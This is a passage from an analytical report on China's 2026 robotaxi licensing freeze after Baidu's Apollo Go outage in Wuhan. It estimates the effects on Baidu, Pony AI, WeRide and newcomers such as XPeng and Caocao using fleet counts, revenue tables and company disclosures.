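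| Change in rides outside Wuhan, first to second quarter | Wuhan rides in first quarter | Wuhan's share |
|---|---|---|
| −50% | 1.2 million | 38% |
| −25% | 1.9 million | 58% |
| 0% | 2.2 million | 69% |
| +25% | 2.4 million | 75% |

Wuhan's share of rides was probably more than half, because otherwise Baidu would have had to lose more than a third of its rides in all other cities combined. Wuhan's share of the fleet is harder to estimate, because the figure of more than 1,000 cars there dates from late 2024 and Baidu has not published a current fleet total.

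This dependence on Wuhan may help explain why Baidu's shares fell as far as they did on April 29. Investors did not yet have the second-quarter figure, but some could have guessed how important Wuhan was.

Shenzhen is the best evidence of growth elsewhere. Baidu's management told analysts that by August ride numbers there were rising quickly and the city was among Apollo Go's largest markets, according to *BIDU (Trans)* (2026), Dolphin Research's summary of the call. Apollo Go had obtained approval in Shenzhen in June 2023, so it was not a new market.

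Huxiu cautions against reading too much into the 170% growth. Baidu did not give the number of cars in Shenzhen, the rides per car or the revenue, so an outsider cannot tell whether each car got busier or Baidu put more cars on the road. Adding cars became easier in July, when Shenzhen resumed licensing under looser rules. Shenzhen may also have been one of the cities where Baidu had cut back in the spring, in which case part of the growth was a rebound.

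### The slow return to Wuhan

The Star reported that the suspension took hundreds of cars off the streets for months. On July 9, most were still parked under sunshade covers in out-of-the-way lots, according to the Phoenix commentary by 凤凰网科技. A few had returned to traffic by then.

Passengers could hail a car again on August 3 in three districts, the Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang, according to 凤凰网科技, citing the outlet 读佳 (Dujia). All three are on the southwestern side of the city. The list includes neither Wuchang, across the Yangtze, nor the old commercial center of Hankou.

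Baidu seemed to confirm some kind of reopening two weeks later, when Li told investors that operations in the affected cities had begun to resume. But in November, Huxiu reports, Wuhan officials told a resident in writing that Apollo Go was conducting road tests in the Economic Development Zone to prepare for restoring its commercial pilot in stages. If Apollo Go had been selling rides in three districts, including that zone, since August, it should not have needed to prepare for a commercial return there.

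Both accounts could be true. The August rides may have been free trials or rides with safety drivers, which officials would not count as commercial service. Apollo Go may also have opened in August and then pulled back. Or the officials may have been describing only the next stage, the return of cars with nobody at the wheel. Huxiu reports both the officials' answer and a gradual return to service in some areas, but does not reconcile them.

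The official answer deserves more weight than the August story, which came from a single outlet, because it is later and comes from the authorities who grant the permission. It is also consistent with Baidu's third-quarter results, which did not list Wuhan among the robotaxi highlights. Most likely, Apollo Go had restored limited service in at most three districts by November and had not regained full commercial operation in any of them. Neither Baidu nor the city has published how many cars have returned.

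A partial return also earns less per car than the old service did. Robotaxis need many passengers close together. If there are too few cars, people wait a long time and the cars drive far to reach them, but adding too many spreads the same rides over more vehicles. A service confined to three districts loses every trip that starts or ends elsewhere in the city. Where cars have safety drivers, Baidu also pays the wages that driverless operation was supposed to save.

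### What did Baidu tell investors?

When Baidu presented its first-quarter results in May, the Wuhan service had been shut for more than six weeks. Li told investors that "Apollo Go also had a strong quarter", citing the 3.2 million rides and what he called the continued scaling of operations, according to MarketBeat (2026). That was true of the quarter, but the quarter had ended on the night of the outage, so it was a poor guide to the state of the business in May.

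Baidu was less open about ride numbers in August than in May. The robotaxi section of its May press release began with the quarterly total. The August release (Baidu, 2026) omitted that total and didn't mention Wuhan. It opened with expansion abroad, then gave totals of 28 cities and over 350 million kilometers driven. Baidu disclosed only on the call that rides had fallen to about 1 million.

In his prepared remarks on that call, Li did not explicitly mention Wuhan or the outage. He described the effect on rides as temporary. He came closest to acknowledging a fault when he said Baidu had carried out a "systematic review" to make its driving systems more robust and its operating procedures more rigorous. He did not explain what had failed in March or what engineers had changed, so the account of cars losing their cloud link remained unconfirmed.

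Li said Apollo Go's driverless cars had averaged one airbag deployment per 14.4 million kilometers up to the end of June. That works out to about 17 deployments over the 240 million driverless kilometers in Baidu's release. The rate is a useful measure of serious crashes, but it has no bearing on the Wuhan failure, because a car that merely stops in the road does not set off an airbag.

None of the analysts pressed him on it. Dolphin Research's summary lists seven questions, and the only one about robotaxis concerned Chinese policy and the balance between home and foreign markets. Management answered that clearer rules should raise standards and build public trust. Li's plan for the rest of 2026 was to improve safety, expand abroad, enlarge the fleet and bring more cities to break-even.

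### Lost fares and the break-even claim

Baidu does not disclose Apollo Go's revenue or average fare. Its results divide the AI business into cloud infrastructure, applications and marketing, which add up to the total within rounding, so there is no separate line for robotaxis.

Assuming a ride brings in 20 yuan, losing between 2.2 and 3.8 million rides would have cost Baidu roughly 44 to 76 million yuan (about $6 to $11 million) in the second quarter. That is about 0.1 to 0.2% of its revenue for the quarter, which was 31.3 billion yuan. If the average fare were twice as high, the loss would still be under half a percent of revenue.

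The outage reduced Baidu's profit by less than the fares it lost, because parked cars use no electricity and need little cleaning, but they still lose value. When Baidu introduced its sixth-generation robotaxi, the RT6, in 2024, it put the cost at 204,600 yuan per vehicle, 60% less than the previous model, according to Huxiu. If Baidu wrote the cars off over five years, a thousand of them would lose about 14 million yuan in value over four idle months. The previous generation cost more, so a mixed fleet would lose somewhat more.

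Repairs and the safety review also cost money, but Baidu has not published a figure for either. Its research and development spending rose by 226 million yuan from the first quarter to the second, while selling and administrative costs fell. Baidu attributed the research and development increase mainly to personnel-related expenses, some of which may have been for engineers working on the review.

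The greater harm was probably to Baidu's case that robotaxis can make money. In August 2025, Li said that Apollo Go had broken even per vehicle in Wuhan, meaning that an average car's fares covered the direct cost of running it. That measure leaves out research and head-office costs, so Apollo Go as a whole could still have been losing money, and companies differ in which expenses they count. Even so, it was Baidu's best evidence that the business could work, and it came from the city where the service then shut down.

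Huxiu argues that Wuhan's result depended on local conditions that Baidu would have to rebuild in each new place, including demand, the density of cars, charging and maintenance sites, and official permission to charge for driverless rides. The outage showed how easily that permission could be lost. A break-even calculation based on months of normal service leaves out the cost of a city closing the service for half a year. If such shutdowns happened once every few years, a car that barely covered its costs in normal service would lose money over its life.

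Baidu stood by the claim in August 2026, when management told analysts that Apollo Go had broken even in markets with relatively low fares and argued that the same cheap vehicles could do better where fares are higher. That may be right, but the statement referred to past results, and most of the company's Wuhan cars were earning nothing that summer.

### Changes inside the driving unit

The July commentary by 凤凰网科技 also reports upheaval at Baidu's Intelligent Driving Group, which runs Apollo Go. Chen Jingkai, the group's chief scientist, who helped build the service, announced that he was leaving. Li Yuxin, a manager under 40 known for releasing products quickly, moved from another post to take over Apollo Go's product side.

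According to the same article, managers stopped treating test mileage and the number of permits as their main goals and instead aimed for a positive gross profit and a workable business model. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, so this target is similar to breaking even on each vehicle, but it applies to the whole business.

The article gives no reason for Chen's departure and no evidence linking it to the outage, although the timing suggests a connection. Baidu was also interested in profit before the outage, and was already announcing break-even in Wuhan in the summer of 2025. A long shutdown may have made profitability more urgent, though it also made it harder to reach. Giving a product manager the influence a scientist once had would fit a shift toward commercial results, but it would be an odd response to a failure that better engineering is needed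 to fix.

After the outage, Baidu stopped leading its public reports with rides, the figure closest to revenue, and gave more prominence to distance and the number of cities. The city count rose from 28 in August to 30 in October. It includes places where Apollo Go only runs tests, so it can keep rising while the number of paying passengers falls.

### Did attention move to chips?

The Phoenix commentary ends with the broader claim that Baidu needed a new story for investors once its robotaxis were parked, and found one in its chip subsidiary, Kunlunxin, for which it was seeking a stock-market valuation of up to $50 billion. This is an opinion about investors' mood, and the article cites no trading data or survey to support it.

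There is some evidence that attention shifted from Baidu's robotaxis to its chips after the outage. On the August call, Li began his review of the business with Kunlunxin, the chip company, and ended with Apollo Go, the robotaxi service. But Baidu had announced Kunlunxin's listing in January, almost three months before the outage, and analysts on the call asked one question about each business.

A simpler explanation is that chips and cloud computing were bringing in far more money. Revenue from AI cloud infrastructure reached 8.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, up 94% on the year. On the November call, management described it as the key driver of overall growth, according to Eastmoney's *百度Q3电话会* (2026). Growth at that rate would have drawn investors' attention even without the Wuhan outage.

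### The size of the remaining fleet

It is difficult to judge how far Apollo Go has recovered because Baidu has not published its fleet size. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) listed the figure as undisclosed in May, when Pony AI and WeRide were both publishing theirs.

Baidu's cars drove 34 million kilometers in the third quarter, or about 370,000 a day. If a working robotaxi covers 200 to 300 kilometers a day, a rough guess is that 1,200 to 1,850 cars were in use, including those abroad. The number may have been higher because test cars drive less. The estimate excludes any cars still parked in Wuhan.

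On November 3, Reuters' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) still described Apollo Go as China's largest robotaxi operator, but gave no fleet or ride numbers to support that ranking. Baidu was also still investing in the technology, and had just introduced Apollo World, an AI system that can generate up to 100,000 kilometers of simulated driving a day to train its cars.

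## How did Pony AI and WeRide keep growing during the freeze?

Pony AI's robotaxi fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in late March 2026 to 1,975 at the end of June, and WeRide's passed 1,800 by the end of July, even though the license freeze was supposed to stop companies from adding cars. Most likely, both companies counted new cars before those cars were earning fares. Meanwhile, cars that already had licenses gave more rides over larger areas, and part of WeRide's growth was abroad. Some cities may also have kept approving cars, but the evidence for that is weaker.

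Pony AI added cars much faster once permits resumed. The freeze may have held it back, although its factories were also still increasing production.

### The fleet counts

Pony AI set its first target for 2026 months before the outage. In November 2025, Caixin's *Pony AI Plans to Triple Robotaxi Fleet to 3,000 by 2026* (2025) reported the plan, which implies a fleet of about 1,000 at the time. On May 26, with the freeze still in force, the company raised the target to more than 3,500 in *PONY AI Inc. Reports First Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026). WeRide's target was 2,600 robotaxis worldwide. Its chief financial officer, Jennifer Li, told investors on May 13 that this target was on track, according to the call transcript published by WeRide (2026).

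| 2026 | Pony AI, worldwide | WeRide, worldwide | WeRide, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | about 1,500 | no figure | about 800 |
| April 30 | no figure | about 1,300 | about 1,000 |
| May 24 | 1,776 | no figure | no figure |
| June 30 | 1,975 | no figure | no figure |
| July 31 | no figure | over 1,800 | no figure |
| September 30 | 2,768 | no figure | no figure |
| October 31 | no figure | over 2,300 | no figure |
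| Year-end target | 3,500 | 2,600 | none |

Pony AI's June count comes from its half-year report to the American securities regulator, *Form 6-K* (2026), and its September count from its third-quarter filing in Hong Kong, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide's July count comes from its second-quarter release, WeRide (2026), and its October count from its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

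Pony AI added about 4 cars a day in the two months before late May and almost 8 a day from then until the end of September. The June 30 count splits that second period close to when the freeze began to lift.

| Period | Cars Pony AI added | Days | Cars per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March to May 24 | about 250 | about 60 | about 4 |
| May 25 to June 30 | 199 | 37 | 5.4 |
| July 1 to September 30 | 793 | 92 | 8.6 |
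| October 1 to December 31 (needed for 3,500) | 732 | 92 | 8.0 |

Growth was slow until June and jumped when cities began issuing permits again, as it would have under a real limit on new cars. But growth in the slow months was not clearly slower than before the outage. If Pony AI had 1,000 cars in late November and 1,500 in late March, it was also adding about 4 a day before the outage. If it reached 1,000 only at the end of the year, it was adding closer to 6 a day.

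The jump in output could well have happened without the freeze. Pony AI was introducing its seventh-generation robotaxi in three versions, built with the carmakers BAIC, GAC and Toyota, and assembly lines usually start slowly before speeding up.

The freeze could have reduced Pony AI's fleet by at most about 300 cars by midyear. The fleet would have been that much larger if the company had added cars at its summer pace from the ministries' meeting on April 14 to the end of June. The true number was probably lower, since the factories may not have been able to build that fast in April. If Pony AI reaches 3,500 cars by December 31, it will have made up the loss, at least as measured against its own target.

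WeRide's worldwide fleet count rose steadily, with no jump. It grew by roughly 500 cars from the end of April to the end of July and by roughly 500 more in the next three months, or 5.4 a day in both periods. That is close to the planned delivery rate of 5.5 a day, based on the 2,000 purpose-built robotaxis WeRide planned to take during 2026 from Farizon, Geely's commercial-vehicle brand. Carmakers rarely deliver so evenly, so the match may be partly luck. Still, a fleet count that rises with deliveries regardless of permits probably includes cars that are waiting for them.

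### What the chief executives told investors

WeRide's founder and chief executive, Tony Han, confirmed the freeze on the May 13 call, telling a Bank of America analyst that regulators had "basically halted the new approvals for the added autonomous driving vehicles". He said cars already in service were still running and their orders were rising. He called the halt a short-term adjustment and said central and local officials had assured WeRide of their support.

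Han's account is better evidence than anything in the original press reports because he spoke under his own name, had been discussing the matter with regulators, and had little reason to invent a restriction on his own business. It also matches Bloomberg's report that companies could not add cars to existing fleets.

Thirteen days later, however, Pony AI's chief executive, James Peng, told investors that current policy discussions and updates "do not have any direct impact on our business" (*First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). He was answering a question about regulation, and he cited the higher fleet target he had announced minutes earlier as evidence.

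However, the higher year-end target is weak evidence about May. On the day it raised the target, Pony AI needed to add almost 8 cars a day for the rest of the year, about twice its recent pace. It could do that only if cities were approving cars in the second half of the year, so Pony AI must have expected any restriction to be short. Its chief financial officer, Leo Wang, attributed the higher target to rising orders, break-even operations in two cities and interest from partners who would buy cars, and did not mention permits. In August the company added that the target depended on market conditions, regulatory approvals and its partners' progress.

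Han's and Peng's statements can both be true if Pony AI had enough approved cars to keep it busy until the summer, because a three-month halt would then have had no "direct impact" on it.

### Licenses that the companies already had

Pony AI obtained a demonstration-operation license in Guangzhou in April 2026, the month of the freeze. The company does not give the exact date. The license was either one of the last issued under the old conditions, before the April 14 meeting, or an exception to the freeze issued later that month.

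Either way, the license mattered a great deal. Pony AI, which had mainly served Guangzhou's outlying districts of Nansha and Panyu, now moved into Haizhu, in the city center. By mid-August its service also covered Tianhe and Huangpu, and its operating area in the city had grown by over 300 square kilometers since January. By mid-November it had joined its central and southern zones into one area of more than 1,000 square kilometers. Pony AI already operated in Guangzhou, and Bloomberg's list of prohibitions did not include expansion within an existing city.

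WeRide grew in Guangzhou in the same way. Its service area there was 97% larger at the end of April than at the end of 2025, and it had tripled by the time of the company's half-year report in August. Some or all of the second increase came during the freeze.

A larger service area makes each robotaxi more useful because it can accept only trips that start and end where it is allowed to drive. Pony AI's average weekly paid orders were 119% higher in the four weeks to May 24 than in January. The January period ended before the Lunar New Year holiday, so the baseline was not unusually quiet. Over the same time, the fleet grew by perhaps 50 to 70%, so the average car must have taken about a third more orders, even if every car in the count was in service.

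WeRide's Chinese cars also got busier, averaging over 17 rides a day each in the first quarter and over 21 in the second, an increase of 24%. According to WeRide, revenue from rides in China rose about 140% over the same two quarters. After accounting for the extra rides per car, revenue still grew by a factor of 1.94 (2.40 divided by 1.24), which must have come from more working cars, higher average fares, or both. Longer trips across a larger service area could have raised fares, but probably not enough to explain all of that growth. WeRide therefore seems to have put many more cars into paid service in a quarter when, according to Han, approvals for additional cars were halted.

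Existing licenses can explain this if regulators had approved the cars before mid-April and WeRide started using them over the following weeks. WeRide's Chinese fleet had just grown from about 800 cars in late March to about 1,000 at the end of April, and some of the new cars would have been ready for passengers only in May or June.

Earlier licenses explain less of the growth in fleet counts. A city license lets a company offer a service, but Han's remark was about approvals for the cars themselves. Pony AI makes a similar distinction in its third-quarter filing, where it reports adding "newly permitted" driverless cars to a service already running in Shanghai's Pudong district. A company with a valid city license could still have had new cars waiting for permission to join its service.

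### Cars abroad and cars that partners own

Operators could expand their worldwide fleets without Chinese permits by sending cars abroad. WeRide had about 300 of its 1,300 robotaxis abroad at the end of April, and its Middle Eastern fleet grew from about 400 cars at the end of July to about 600 at the end of October. That increase made up about 40% of the company's worldwide growth in those three months.

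WeRide stopped giving a separate count for China after April, but its Middle Eastern figures put an upper limit on the Chinese fleet. It had about 1,400 robotaxis outside the Middle East at the end of July and about 1,700 at the end of October. These totals include Singapore and Europe, where its services were still small. The Chinese fleet therefore probably grew by between 200 and 400 cars from the end of April to the end of July, mostly while the freeze was in force. Cars abroad explain only part of WeRide's growth during the freeze.

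Foreign markets explain almost none of Pony AI's growth. It had opened public services in four of them by May, but these services seem to have been tiny. In Zagreb, the capital of Croatia, its cars covered just over 200,000 kilometers between April 8 and October 31. That is roughly 1,000 kilometers a day, which five cars could cover by driving 200 kilometers each. Pony AI also cites more than 4,000 robotaxis under agreements being negotiated abroad, but the 2,768 doesn't include these future deployments.

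Pony AI's count includes cars that belong to others. In what it calls joint deployment, a partner may pay for the vehicles, provide local staff or bring in customers, while Pony AI supplies the driving technology and support, and the two share the proceeds. The ride-hailing company OnTime Mobility is one such partner in China. Joint deployment explains how Pony AI could pay for a larger fleet, but not how the cars got onto the road, because a partner's car in Guangzhou needs a test or passenger permit just as Pony AI's own cars do.

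### Cars built but not yet carrying passengers

Pony AI's published fleet figure appears to count cars produced rather than cars in service. The company said in its May results that its robotaxi fleet "has exceeded 1,700 units", and the footnote to that number reads, "As of May 24, 2026, 1,776 Robotaxi vehicles had been produced." A car can enter this count before it has a license, an equipped depot or any passengers. The freeze could therefore have stopped every new car from entering service without slowing the growth of the published figure.

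The footnote does not give the number of idle cars among the 1,776. Pony AI dropped the word "produced" from its June and September counts, so it may have changed the definition. If the June count covered only cars in use, the true increase from May to June was larger than 199. In August the company said that all its seventh-generation robotaxis, including the BAIC, GAC and Toyota models, were in daily service, which may mean every car or only every model. In November it made the narrower claim that all three models had entered fully driverless commercial operation.

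WeRide's own figures suggest that many of its Chinese cars were earning little or nothing. In the third quarter its robotaxi revenue passed 100 million yuan ($15 million) for the first time, and more than 90% of it came from abroad. If the total was only just over 100 million, China contributed at most about 10 million yuan. WeRide also reports that its Chinese cars averaged 21 orders a day. At that rate, a thousand cars would complete about 1.9 million rides in the 92-day quarter, and 10 million yuan would come to about 5 yuan (75 cents) a ride.

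No robotaxi service could cover its costs at 5 yuan a ride. A car that costs 200,000 yuan and lasts five years loses 10,000 yuan of its value every quarter, slightly more than the revenue from 1,930 rides at that fare, before any spending on electricity, cleaning or insurance. Yet WeRide reports that it was covering its direct costs in Guangzhou that quarter. The revenue corresponds to only about 260 cars working at full pace if the average fare was 20 yuan, or about 520 if it was 10 yuan.

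This calculation depends on what WeRide counts as an order. If many orders were free or heavily discounted trips, more cars could have been in use than it suggests. A partner could also have kept part of the fares, but Li told investors in May that WeRide was still trying to make its Chinese service attractive enough for outside owners, so WeRide presumably owned most of the cars. The 21 orders are probably an average for cars in active passenger service, and the rest of the Chinese fleet was being tested, being prepared for service or parked.

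That gap existed in the third quarter, when permits were coming back, so the freeze is not the only reason for it. A growing fleet always includes cars that are not yet in service. But neither company's fleet count can show whether the freeze worked, because neither is limited to cars that had permission to carry passengers.

### Did some cities keep approving cars?

If the freeze was looser in some places, the companies could have added cars there. Guangzhou is the most likely place. It gave Pony AI its new license in April, and both companies expanded their service there in the following months. City officials were evidently not trying to keep robotaxis out of public view. In early May, days after Bloomberg's report, they included Pony AI's cars among the recommended ways to get home from a series of stadium concerts, according to the company's chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou.

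Han's statement is the main evidence against this explanation. Guangzhou is the center of WeRide's Chinese business, so if its officials had kept approving additional cars in May, Han would have had strong reason to tell investors. Instead, he described the halt without mentioning any exceptions. A city can welcome a robotaxi service and let it cover more streets while still refusing plates for new vehicles.

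Uneven treatment is easier to see after the freeze than during it. Shenzhen was issuing road-test permits by July and Shanghai had approved more driverless cars for Pony AI by November, but other cities took much longer.

### New cities: Changsha and Hangzhou

Entry into new cities is a better measure of the freeze's effect than fleet size, because a company needs a city's permission to start driving there. Pony AI was preparing to enter two new cities, Changsha in central China and Hangzhou near Shanghai. In April it told Bloomberg that work in both was "progressing as planned". In August it told shareholders that it had expanded its "commercial footprint" into both cities in March.

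That phrase probably meant that Pony AI had announced a partnership or opened a local office in Changsha in March. It cannot have meant a commercial service, because the company did not receive its road-test permit there until November 30, eight months after the supposed expansion and seven months after its assurance to Bloomberg. Paid rides would have to come later still.

Hangzhou moved faster than Changsha. In its November 18 results, Pony AI reported that it had begun deployment in Hangzhou, in the large southwestern city of Chongqing and in Hengqin, a district of Zhuhai next to Macau, but it did not list Changsha. "Deployment" may mean anything from mapping streets to carrying passengers, and the company gave no dates, so Hangzhou's lead could have been a few weeks or several months.

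The freeze alone would not explain this order, because it applied to Changsha and Hangzhou at the same time. Chongqing and Hengqin overtook Changsha although Pony AI had mentioned neither to Bloomberg in April. Something specific to Changsha probably held it back, such as slower officials, new city rules or a lower priority within Pony AI. Changsha is in Hunan, where the Hello accident happened, so its officials may have been especially cautious, though this is only a guess.

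WeRide had meanwhile planned to enter another of China's first-tier cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen). In the China section of its November results, it described new coverage only in Guangzhou, where it was already operating. The plan may have been delayed, or it may never have been due by November.

These records can't show that the freeze delayed any particular city, because neither company published a planned date for any of them. Pony AI's only deadline was to be in more than 20 cities worldwide by the end of the year. In November it still described that goal as achievable, but gave the number as 20 rather than "over 20". The freeze lasted about three months, so even if Changsha had been ready to issue its permit in mid-April, the freeze would not explain at least four of the seven and a half months until November 30, unless the city resumed licensing much later than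 Shenzhen did.

The freeze probably still caused some delay. It barred new test projects and expansion into new cities, and Pony AI named no new Chinese city that it had entered on a specific date between April and July. When the company said it was "progressing as planned," it was describing its own preparations, which it could continue without a permit.

### Fares and vehicle sales

Pony AI's robotaxi revenue doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the third, but much of the increase came from selling cars to partners rather than driving passengers.

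Pony AI does not publish its fare revenue in dollars, but this can be estimated from its accounts, which break down revenue by business and also by type (products or services). The three businesses are robotaxis, self-driving trucks, and "intelligent solutions", which are mainly onboard computers sold to makers of delivery robots and similar machines. The truck business earns its money from hauling freight, which is a service. If the truck business sells no products, Pony AI's product revenue can come only from intelligent solutions or from robotaxis sold to partners.

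In the third quarter, product revenue was $19.4 million and total intelligent solutions revenue was $8.9 million. Even if all the intelligent solutions revenue came from products, the other $10.5 million of product revenue must have come from robotaxi sales. Total robotaxi revenue was $17.8 million, so fares, license fees and other services brought in at most $7.2 million. The same method works for the earlier quarters.

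| Pony AI, 2026 (US$ million) | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 34.3 | 36.2 | 44.6 |
| Robotaxi revenue | 8.6 | 12.1 | 17.8 |
| Vehicle sales (at least) | 2.0 | 5.9 | 10.5 |
| Fares and other services (at most) | 6.5 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Fare growth on the year | +456.5% | +849.3% | almost +400% |
| Operating loss | 58.3 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| Net loss | 53.5 | 45.4 | 136.3 |

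Vehicle sales therefore made up at least 59% of robotaxi revenue in the third quarter, compared with at least 24% in the first. Caixin's *Pony AI’s Robotaxi Revenue Jumps as Asset-Light Push Gains Traction* (2026) linked the second quarter's 691% revenue increase partly to the shift toward partners who pay for the cars.

Fare revenue almost certainly rose in the spring, when paid orders more than doubled. The row for fares gives only upper limits, so it doesn't rule out a rise. Pony AI's growth rates also suggest one. If its fare revenue was about equal in the first two quarters of 2025, year-over-year increases of 456.5% and 849.3% would mean that it rose by about 70% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. The freeze was in force for most of that second quarter, but it did not prevent existing cars from earning more.

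The percentages are a poor guide to how quickly revenue was growing. Robotaxi revenue rose by $5.7 million from the second quarter to the third, even though its year-on-year growth rate fell from 691% to 165%. The rate fell because revenue in the same quarters of 2025 had jumped from $1.5 million to $6.7 million, which gave the third quarter a much higher base.

The $10.5 million in sales also gives a rough idea of how many cars partners were buying. That is about 70 million yuan, so at an assumed price of 300,000 yuan per car, partners bought around 235 cars in the third quarter, or 30% of the 793 that joined the fleet. The assumed price is plausible because Pony AI hopes to bring the cost of parts, including the vehicle itself, below 230,000 yuan by mid-2027.

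Huxiu's analysis of the third-quarter results distinguishes three kinds of income. Selling a car brings in money once, on delivery, while license fees depend on the car staying in use and shares of operating revenue depend on passengers. Product revenue grew 124.5% in the first nine months, but service revenue grew only 66.0%. Huxiu argues that if partners cannot find enough passengers for the cars they have bought, they will not order more, and the other two kinds of income will also suffer.

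Pony AI's total robotaxi revenue is a weak measure of the freeze's effect. The company could book the sale of a car to a Chinese partner while the car was waiting for a permit, or sell it to a partner abroad, where it didn't need a Chinese permit. Fare revenue would be a far better measure, but the company doesn't publish it.

WeRide's revenue rose even faster, from a lower level.

| WeRide, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
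|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue (million yuan) | 114 | about 230 | 321.5 |
| Daily rides per car in China | over 17 | over 21 | 21 |
| Highest daily rides per car in China | 28 | 28 | 33 |

Robotaxis were only one source of WeRide's revenue. Its Level 4 vehicles, which include robotaxis, vans, buses and street sweepers, together brought in 130 million yuan in the second quarter, according to Gasgoo's *WeRide Posts 230 Million Yuan in Q2 Revenue*. WeRide also sells driver-assistance systems to carmakers, which the freeze did not affect. In the third quarter, 45.7% of its total revenue came from abroad.

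Rides per car stopped rising in the third quarter, just as cities resumed licensing. This could be because new cars took some of the additional passengers, or because demand leveled off after a strong spring.

### Losses and break-even

Both companies lost money throughout, and the freeze had no clear effect on the losses of either. Pony AI's operating loss grew by about $10 million from the first quarter to the third, mostly because it spent more on research and development. Its net loss is less informative because it includes gains and losses on shares the company holds in other businesses. Gains on those shares reduced the net loss in the second quarter, and losses on them were the main reason it reached $136.3 million in the third.

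WeRide lost 389 million yuan in the first quarter and 310 million in the third. 凤凰网's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026) explains that departing employees gave up share awards WeRide had already recorded as an expense, and reversing that expense reduced the third-quarter loss. Excluding share-based pay and similar items, that loss was 337 million yuan, 22.1% more than a year earlier. WeRide spent 1.45 times its revenue on research and development.

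Both companies had enough cash to keep building through the freeze. Pony AI had $1.15 billion at the end of September. It used $78 million in the third quarter, including capital spending, and could continue at that rate for more than three and a half years. WeRide's cash, deposits and short-term investments fell to 4.66 billion yuan in nine months, a drop of about 2.47 billion by 凤凰网's calculation. Its management expects the money to last over four years, but at the pace of those nine months it would last about 17 months. Some of the drop came from share buybacks, which WeRide could stop, so the money will probably last for a period between those two estimates.

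Both companies reported that their individual cars at least broke even in some cities. Pony AI announced break-even unit economics for the whole of Guangzhou in November 2025 and for Shenzhen in February 2026, both before the freeze. According to Huxiu, its calculation includes depreciation, charging, maintenance, remote assistance, insurance and ground staff, but not the cost of opening new cities or expanding abroad. WeRide reported positive unit economics in Guangzhou for the third quarter of 2026 but, as 凤凰网 notes, did not publish the profit or loss per car.

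A halt on new cars may help these figures for a while. If demand keeps growing while the fleet doesn't, each car gets more rides, and the company spends less on opening new areas. That might have contributed to WeRide's 24% increase in rides per car in the second quarter. But both companies still need to grow, because a few profitable cities don't yet earn enough to cover the rest of either business. In the third quarter, Pony AI's gross profit from all its businesses was $7.9 million, while its operating expenses were $76.6 million.

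### A cheaper insurance premium

In 2026, Pony AI renewed the insurance on its seventh-generation robotaxis at a premium 19% lower per vehicle than a year earlier, according to its third-quarter filing. A robotaxi's premium was then about 40% of that for a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025.

An insurer has money at stake, so its prices are a more independent judgment of risk than a company's own safety claims. In simplified form, a premium is

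premium = expected number of claims × average cost of a claim + expenses and profit

A 19% fall in the premium could come from 19% fewer claims at the same average cost, or from 10% fewer claims that each cost 10% less, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Cheaper repairs would lower the premium even if the cars crashed just as often, and Pony AI has cut the cost of its self-driving equipment by 70% from the previous generation. Larger fleets can also negotiate discounts, and insurers may accept thin margins to win business in a new market.

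Pony AI also does not say how far its robotaxis and human taxis drive, or what their insurance policies cover. A taxi that two drivers share around the clock travels farther than most cars, so it has more opportunities to crash. Without premiums per kilometer for the same cover, the 40% figure cannot show that a robotaxi is 60% less risky.

The lower premium suggests that insurers had not become more worried about Pony AI's cars, and it fits the company's claim of a good safety record. But it has little to do with the risk that led to the freeze, because motor insurance mainly pays for injuries and damage, and the Wuhan outage caused no reported injuries. Pony AI says its cars can drive without a network connection and pull over if a component fails, which should make a similar outage less likely. The premium cannot confirm that, because a fault that stops many cars at once might lead to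 no claims for years and then many in one evening.

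## Did the freeze delay XPeng, Caocao and other newcomers?

The freeze did not make XPeng or Caocao miss any launch date they had published before it. XPeng had planned to start a trial passenger service in the second half of 2026, and on October 26 it announced approval for one in Guangzhou. Caocao still expects to begin producing its purpose-built robotaxi in 2027, the year it gave in April. Momenta, a newcomer to Shenzhen, received one of the first permits after the freeze.

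However, these plans were too loose to reveal a short delay. A company with a target of "the second half of the year" could be held up by a three-month freeze and still meet it. The most likely delay was in Hangzhou, where Caocao had permission in April to test cars without a safety driver but did not start until late July.

### Why a halt should hurt newcomers more

During a freeze, a company with licensed cars keeps carrying passengers, while a company without any has to wait. Suppose an established operator has 1,000 licensed cars, a newcomer has none, and each planned to add 100 at the start of every month. In a three-month freeze, both lose the same amount of service, but the newcomer loses all the service it had planned for those months.

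| Illustration, three months | Established operator | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed cars at the start | 1,000 | 0 |
| Planned service (car-months) | 3,600 | 600 |
| Service under the freeze (car-months) | 3,000 | 0 |
| Loss | 17% | 100% |

The established operator can also recover some of its loss, because passengers who would have taken the new cars may take its existing ones. This may have helped WeRide in the second quarter. A newcomer has no cars in service to serve that demand, and it misses the chance to learn where passengers like to be picked up and what a ride actually costs.

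But a freeze delays a company only if it blocks a permit that the company is ready to use. In simplified form:

delay = end of the freeze − date the company would otherwise have received its next permit

How long the freeze delayed a company depends on when it would otherwise have received a permit. If permitting resumed on July 21, a company due for a permit on April 15 lost almost 14 weeks, and one due on July 1 lost about three. A company that would not have been ready until August lost no time, unless a backlog of applications slowed the city down.

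XPeng, Caocao and Momenta already had permission to test somewhere in China when the freeze became public, so they could keep developing their cars. XPeng and Caocao also had large businesses to support them in the meantime. XPeng's revenue was 24.3 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Caocao's was 20.2 billion yuan in 2025.

A freeze is most dangerous for start-ups with no permit and no other income. These start-ups rarely publish timetables, so most of the evidence on newcomers comes from the companies best able to wait out a freeze.

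### XPeng's timetable and its car

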